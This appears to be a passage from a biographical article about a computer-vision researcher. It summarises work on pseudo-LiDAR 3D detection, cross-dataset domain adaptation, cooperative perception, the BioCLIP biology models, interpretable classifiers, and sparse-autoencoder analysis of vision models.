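Another criticism concerns the data used to train the single-camera versions. In *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?*, Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2020) found that the depth network behind these versions had trained on 1,226 of KITTI's 3,769 validation images, or 32.5%. The network therefore estimated depth unusually well on those images, which inflated the detectors' validation scores. Ma and colleagues' detector, for example, scored 18.2% on moderately difficult cars in validation but 8.7% on the official test,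 which had no such overlap.

Simonelli and colleagues then retrained a depth network without any image from within 200 m of the detection data. The scores became 10.6% and 7.4%, a gap about as large as they reported for ordinary single-camera detectors. The gap was still ten points for the easiest cars, which they suggested might be due to similar-looking streets. They advised researchers to compare methods only on the official test, where the published single-camera versions of pseudo-LiDAR had no lead over detectors that work directly from the image. These systems had ranked their boxes by how clearly a car showed in the picture. As a partial remedy, Simonelli and colleagues also took the estimated quality of the 3D box into account, which raised the test score of Ma and colleagues' detector from 10.2% to 12.5%.

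Wang, Chao and their co-authors had already warned of the overlap in 2018. They presented their own single-camera results as an upper bound, and for two cameras they retrained the depth network on images outside the validation set. The criticism therefore doesn't apply to the main pseudo-LiDAR results. Still, their two-camera system scored eight points lower on the test set than on the validation set (37.2% versus 45.3%), while the same detector with LiDAR dropped by less than two.

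Detection is harder with one camera than with two, because the program has no disparity to measure and must judge depth from appearance. Weng and Kitani (2019), in *Monocular 3D Object Detection with Pseudo-LiDAR Point Cloud*, applied the Cornell team's approach to single images and found the points so noisy that even the size of a car was hard to predict. Park, Ambruș and colleagues (2021), in *Is Pseudo-Lidar needed for Monocular 3D Object detection?*, dropped the point cloud. Their network still relied heavily on depth estimation, but as pretraining instead of as a separate step. It first learned to estimate depth from about 15 million video frames with LiDAR measurements, and then learned to draw boxes with nearly all the same weights. It reached 16.3% on KITTI's test, against 13.3% for the previous best single-camera method.

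### Cars of different sizes

KITTI's pictures were taken in daylight and clear weather in one mid-sized German city and the countryside around it. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which Chao co-wrote, examines how well detectors work elsewhere. The team converted four newer datasets to KITTI's format: Argoverse from Miami and Pittsburgh, Lyft from Palo Alto, Waymo from Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, and nuScenes from Boston and Singapore. They trained two LiDAR detectors on each of the five datasets and tested them on the others. Making a model trained on one kind of data work on another is called domain adaptation.

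Accuracy fell sharply when detectors were tested on a dataset they had not trained on. On Waymo's easiest cars, PointRCNN scored 85.3% when trained on Waymo and 11.9% when trained on KITTI. The sensors differ considerably between datasets, and a car in Waymo has about ten times as many laser points on it as one in nuScenes. But when the team lowered the required overlap between predicted and true boxes to 0.4, detectors trained on each dataset found KITTI's cars about equally well. The detectors were finding the cars but drawing the boxes inaccurately, much as Chao's fine-tuned classifiers still recognised classes that they no longer predicted.

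The detector's main error was the size of its boxes. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a Ford pickup about five metres long, while in Germany it was the four-metre Volkswagen Golf. A sensor sees only one side of a car, so the detector estimates where the far side is from the cars it was trained on. A box that is 20% too short and 10% too small in width and height overlaps the true one by at most 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.65, which is below the 0.7 threshold. When the team corrected only the size of each detected car's box, the KITTI detector's score on Waymo rose from 11.9% to 77.1%.

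In practice nobody knows the true size of each car, but average sizes are available from sales figures or vehicle registries. The team's correction, called statistical normalization, adds the difference in average car height, width and length between the two places to every labelled box in the original training data. It then stretches or shrinks the laser points inside each box to match, and fine-tunes the detector on the altered scenes. The method needs no labelled data from the new place.

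| 3D AP on the easiest cars, % | KITTI to Waymo | Waymo to KITTI | KITTI to Argoverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.9 | 13.1 | 27.7 |
| Size difference added to the finished boxes | 16.2 | 3.9 | 9.0 |
| Statistical normalization | 53.3 | 48.7 | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning on ten labelled scenes | 70.9 | 67.0 | 49.2 |
| Training on the new place's own data | 85.3 | 82.5 | 57.8 |

Resizing the finished boxes often made the results worse. The detector already adjusts its boxes a little for larger or smaller cars, so adding the full difference overcorrects. A small amount of labelling can help more than knowing the average car sizes. Using ten labelled scenes beat statistical normalization by about 18 points in both directions between KITTI and Waymo, though by only one point on Argoverse. Neither method closes the gap completely, and the experiments cover only cars.

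### Learning from another car's detections

A car that enters a new area may also meet vehicles whose detectors already work well there. In *Learning 3D Perception from Others' Predictions*, Yoo, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked whether the car could use those vehicles' detections as training labels. Chao is the last-named author, and the team again included researchers from Ohio State and Cornell. Sharing detections takes far less data than sharing laser scans, and the other car's owner doesn't have to give away the detector. The two cars can also have different sensors.

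The experiments use recordings from two real cars, a Tesla and a Honda, which drove within 100 m of each other with LiDAR on both. The team used boxes that one car's detector had drawn around vehicles to train a detector for the other car. They counted a vehicle as found if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by at least 0.5, seen from above. Training directly on the first car's boxes gave an average precision (AP) of 22.0%, compared with 58.4% for training on human labels made for the second car. Better detections from the first car would not have helped, since even human labels made from its viewpoint gave only 19.6%.

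The problem was passing boxes from one car to the other. At 60 miles per hour a car travels 2.7 m in a tenth of a second, so a slight delay puts a box in the wrong place, and GPS errors add to the misplacement. The two cars also have different views, so a van might hide a vehicle from one but not the other. This leaves some labels with no visible object and some objects with no label.

To correct the misplaced boxes, the team trained a small network to rate how well a box fits the laser points around it. This is easier than finding a car from scratch, and 40 labelled frames, less than 1% of the training data, were enough. The program tries 512 positions and sizes around each borrowed box, first over a wide area and then close to the best three, and keeps the one the network rates highest. This raised AP to 38.0%.

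To deal with the missing labels, Yoo and colleagues first trained the detector on frames in which the two cars were within 40 m of each other, because nearby cars have much the same view. The detector then labelled all the frames, including objects that the other car had missed, and trained again on those labels. AP reached 56.5%, nearly as high as with the car's own human labels, compared with 45.0% when the detector trained on all the frames from the start.

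The 40 labelled frames are not essential, since training the box-judging network in a driving simulator still gave 52.2%. A tougher comparison is a detector that trained in simulation and then adapted to the real recordings by labelling them itself. It reached 58.0%, and adding the other car's boxes raised this to 60.8%. So the borrowed boxes matter most to a car that has no working detector to start from. The method also assumes that the other car is honest, and Yoo and colleagues leave malicious senders to existing defences.

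Wang, Chao and their co-authors ended the 2018 pseudo-LiDAR paper with a similar idea, in which expensive cars with LiDAR would train the camera-based detectors of cheaper ones. In the 2024 experiments, both cars carried LiDAR. Yoo and colleagues expect the method to work with cameras too, because a camera-based detector also produces 3D boxes, but they left that test for later work.

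## Models for images of living things, and what they have learned

### The Imageomics Institute and BioCLIP

Museums, field cameras and amateur naturalists produce far more photographs of organisms than biologists can inspect. The Imageomics Institute uses machine learning to extract biological traits from such images. Tanya Berger-Wolf, a computational ecologist at Ohio State, leads the institute, which opened in 2021 with $15 million from the NSF. Chao was an investigator there and worked on its image models. He was still publishing with the group in December 2025, a month before he moved to Boston, but it is unclear whether he has kept a formal role at the institute.

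The institute's best-known model is BioCLIP. Samuel Stevens, a doctoral student of Yu Su, built it with Chao and others. Its training set, TreeOfLife-10M, has about 10 million images covering more than 450,000 species and other biological groups. The images come from the Encyclopedia of Life, iNaturalist and a large collection of insect photographs.

BioCLIP starts from CLIP and trains in the same way. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another turns a text into a list of the same length. Training again uses the cross-entropy loss, with the texts in a batch as the classes, so that each image comes to match its own text better than the others. It also applies the loss with the images as the classes, so that each text comes to match its own image better than the others.

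BioCLIP changes the text. An ordinary caption might say "a photo of a blue jay", whereas BioCLIP's text can be the full taxonomic name, *Animalia Chordata Aves Passeriformes Corvidae Cyanocitta cristata*. Clark's nutcracker, a grey bird of the same family, shares the first five words. Because the text network processes words from left to right and the names of related species begin with the same words, the model can use what it learns about one species to place another. The team also mixed in common names and shorter scientific names, so that users do not need to supply the whole hierarchy.

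Across ten classification tests, BioCLIP beat CLIP and other existing models by 16 to 17 percentage points. One test used 400 rare species whose images the team had removed from TreeOfLife-10M, which makes it a stricter test of zero-shot learning than most that use CLIP. The BioCLIP paper won one of the two Best Student Paper Awards at CVPR 2024. Chao also co-wrote the paper on its successor, BioCLIP 2, which was trained on 214 million images. The training labels were only names, but the model's features also group species by habitat and beak size.

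### Classifiers that show which traits they use

A biologist who wants to know which traits set a species apart needs more than its name. Chao and his students built two classifiers that mark those traits on the image, INTR in 2024 and a simpler version, Prompt-CAM, in 2025. Both are transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. A mechanism called attention then updates each list with information from the others, in proportions that the network computes.

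The classifiers described so far compute one list of features per image and keep separate weights for each class. Prompt-CAM reverses this. It adds to an already trained transformer one learned list of numbers per class, called a prompt, which gathers information from the patches by attention. If *z_c* is what the prompt for class *c* has gathered, the score is

*s_c = w · z_c*

with the same weights *w* for every class. Differences in score can therefore come only from what the prompts gathered, and training pushes each prompt towards patches that distinguish its species. A map of the prompt's attention shows where those patches are.

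Attention has several parallel parts, called heads, which may respond to different traits, such as a wing bar or a beak. The team identified the heads that mattered by evening out the attention of one head after another until the prediction changed. In a user study, people recognised about 60% of the traits that Prompt-CAM marked, compared with under 40% for two older interpretable classifiers. Prompt-CAM is slightly less accurate than an ordinary classifier using the same transformer.

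### Sparse autoencoders

Prompt-CAM needs labelled species and shows only what distinguishes them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025), Stevens, Chao, Berger-Wolf and Su tried to list whatever a vision model has learned, without using labels, and then to test the items on the list. They later retitled the paper *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*.

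The difficulty is that single numbers inside a network rarely have one meaning. The same number may be high for feathers, for brickwork and for text. One common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has numbers, by giving each concept a direction, a particular combination of the numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns a patch's list of numbers, *x*, into a much longer list:

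*f(x) = ReLU( W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc )*

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original from the long list:

*x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec*

Training reduces

*‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖f(x)‖₁*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the values in the long list, so training favours using few of them for each patch. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each entry in the long list is a feature, and the matching column of *W_dec* is its direction. The team kept every column at length one because training could otherwise reduce the second term just by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the columns.

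For CLIP, *x* has 768 numbers and the long list has 24,576. The autoencoder trained on 100 million patches from ImageNet, taken from the eleventh of the model's twelve layers. To guess what a feature means, a person looks at the patches on which its value is highest. Stevens and colleagues then test the guess by changing the feature and seeing what happens to the output:

1. Encode the patch's numbers *x* as the long list *f(x)*.
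2. Decode the list to get *x̂*.
3. Record the error, *x − x̂*, which is the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild.
4. Change the value of the chosen feature, for instance to zero.
5. Decode the changed list.
6. Add the recorded error back, and run the rest of the model on the result.

Because the decoder only multiplies and adds, these steps reduce to a single line. If *d_k* is the direction of feature *k*, and its value changes from *f_k* to *f_k′*, the new numbers are

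*x′ = x + (f_k′ − f_k) d_k*

Everything else about the patch stays as it was, including whatever the autoencoder rebuilt badly.

The main example is a photograph of a blue jay. The team had trained a simple classifier on top of CLIP that recognised 200 bird species with 79.9% accuracy. A feature that was active on the jay's wing was also active on blue feathers in other photographs. When the researchers suppressed it, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, which resembles a blue jay without the blue. They give three more similar cases.

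| Bird in the photograph | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

A second set of tests paired DINOv2, a model that learned from images without text, with a classifier that names the contents of each patch. The team suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach scene. The classifier then labeled the sandy patches "earth, ground" or "water", and the other labels hardly changed. Suppressing a "car" feature in a street scene removed all the cars from the classifier's output, but also a van, so the feature was broader than its label.

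CLIP and DINOv2 also learned different features. One CLIP feature responded to car accident photographs, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. Another responded to the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols, but not to the similar-looking Belgian flag. The researchers found DINOv2 features for visual details such as crumpled metal, but none that covered accidents in all these styles. They suggest that captions taught CLIP to group pictures that look different but share a meaning, though the models' different training data could also explain the result.

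### Testing the claim

The bird examples are good evidence that the classifier depends on those particular directions, but weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders reliably find such directions, because the researchers chose the examples. They also chose λ and the learning rate by looking at the resulting features, and they acknowledge that finding a feature worth manipulating still requires a manual search. In the first version's abstract, they wrote that the method can "reliably identify and manipulate" features, while in the revised abstract they call the demonstrations "qualitative, falsifiable".

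A feature's name is also only a guess based on the patches where its value is highest. Attention mixes information from the whole image into every patch, so the cause may lie in another part of it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced features of a larger CLIP model back to the parts of the image that caused them. One feature they labelled "despair" peaked on a patch of bare floor, but the cause was spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, together with a frowning face. They checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand, and most peaked on the part of the image that caused them. Mismatches were rare in the early layers but reached about 14% in layer 22, near the end of the model. Stevens and colleagues also studied a layer near the end of their model, so some of their features may have the same problem.

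In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) used measurements instead of chosen examples. Their co-authors include Berger-Wolf and Su but not Chao. The team trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on ImageNet patches, using the newer model DINOv3. They then looked for the feature that best matched each category in ADE20K, a set of scenes in which people have labelled every object. To score a match, they ranked patches by the feature's value and calculated average precision, the measure used earlier for car detectors.

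| Method | Mean average precision | Share of categories with a good match |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% |

A good match means an average precision of at least 0.3, so even the autoencoder had no good match for nearly three quarters of the categories. It also had an advantage over principal component analysis because it offered 16,384 features to choose from, compared with 256 components. The number of features can't explain the whole result, since k-means had 16,384 clusters and did worst. A more elaborate autoencoder, which keeps only the 64 strongest features per patch and learns general features before specific ones, raised the mean to 0.389 and the share of categories with a good match to 57.6%.

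Perception Encoder, a model that had learned from images paired with text, reached a mean of only 0.110 with the same type of autoencoder. This result seems to conflict with the idea that captions make a model's features more like human concepts. The two may be compatible, because ADE20K's categories are mostly visible objects and materials, while a concept such as "accident" belongs to a whole scene. Still, the result means that the better model to examine depends on what a researcher hopes to find.

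Beattie and colleagues also tried the method on biological images. On photographs of fish, with no body parts labelled in training, it found good matches for seven of ten parts, and the parts that covered few patches were the hardest to recover. The last test concerned *Heliconius* butterflies, a group in which different species have evolved almost identical wings. To find traits that separate two lookalikes, the team gave each image the highest value that a feature reached anywhere in it, then scored the feature by

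*selectivity = 2 · | U / (n₁ n₂) − 0.5 |*

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of images of each butterfly. *U* counts the pairs, one image from each butterfly, in which the first butterfly's image has the higher value. If that happens in 90% of pairs, the selectivity is 0.8. A feature unrelated to the difference between the butterflies has a selectivity of about 0.

An expert among the authors examined the five highest-scoring features for each of three pairs of lookalikes. For every pair, at least three of the five, including the top one, matched traits that biologists already used, such as the fringe of the hindwing. One of the most informative images for a feature turned out to have the wrong species label. This is the closest the work has come to what a biologist would want, since the method needs only species names and produces a short list of features to check. However, all the traits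 were already known, and the authors leave new discoveries to future work.

### How interpretable the features are

Other groups had reported favourable results for such features in vision models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) found them semantically meaningful. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) used a large user study to assess whether a feature has a single meaning. The paper's score measures the similarity between the images that most strongly activate a feature.

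Studies from 2026 question how much such scores can establish. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with one that had random weights. Averaged over all features, the score of Pach and colleagues barely differed between the trained and random ones, although they had designed it for single features, not whole autoencoders.

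Klotz and colleagues instead matched features to the traits people had recorded for the same collection of 200 bird species. They allowed up to three features per trait, because an autoencoder may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. Trained autoencoders did clearly better than the random one but much worse than simple classifiers trained on each trait. The vision model therefore contained information about the birds that the autoencoder's features did not isolate.

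A match can be accidental, for instance if birds with striped bellies tend to sit on similar branches. The team therefore used an image generator to change one trait of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and kept the rest of the picture the same. They scored the features' response as

*Δ_add − Δ_rem*

where *Δ_add* is the average change in the features matched to the new trait, counted as on or off, and *Δ_rem* the change in those matched to the old one. The score is 2 if the first always switch on and the second always switch off, and it was near zero for random weights. It reverses the procedure of Stevens and colleagues, who changed a feature and watched the prediction.

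Larger autoencoders were not reliably better. With one common design, the match to bird traits improved up to 2,048 features, but the response to edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, and tested none above 4,096 features. The blue jay experiment used 24,576 features, but with a different design that works on patches. The result may not apply there, but it is a reason not to assume that more features are better.

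In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set a harder test than fully random weights by fixing only part of each autoencoder at random, either the directions of its features or the pattern in which they become active. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for editing a model's behaviour, against 0.72. The editing result is relevant to the blue jay experiment because the intervention formula works with any direction. A changed prediction therefore shows that the direction matters to the classifier, but not that training the autoencoder was necessary to find it. Repeating the bird experiments with partly random autoencoders would help show whether the training was necessary.

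Even measures of interpretability give conflicting results. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model infer a feature's meaning from captions of image patches, then predict the feature's values on other images. They treated a feature as more interpretable when the predictions were closer to the true values. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the average correlation between predicted and true values ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. This correlation did not track Pach and colleagues' score or how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt its input.

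Some of the low scores may be due to the captions, since a short description of a patch leaves out much of what is in it. The check against human judgement was also small, with 16 people and two features. Scores from people and from the language model correlated at 0.62 over 14 images, but the plausible range ran from 0.13 to 0.87. The results give more reason to distrust any single score than to conclude that the features have no meaning. The test in the butterfly study is more useful to a biologist, since an expert can check each suggested trait against real specimens.

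### Public statements on AI

Chao's public remarks on AI are mostly about its use in science. In February 2024 he spoke about imageomics at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He argued that machine learning, used in the right way, could help scientists with important but laborious problems, and that building in the knowledge biologists have collected over centuries would make the models easier to interpret. He gave his group's trait-finding classifiers as an example, because they don't need people to label the traits.

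In the sparse autoencoder paper, Stevens, Chao and their co-authors conclude that trustworthy AI may depend on people being able to describe what a model has learned, change it, and check the effect. Chao does not appear to have made public statements on AI risk or governance.
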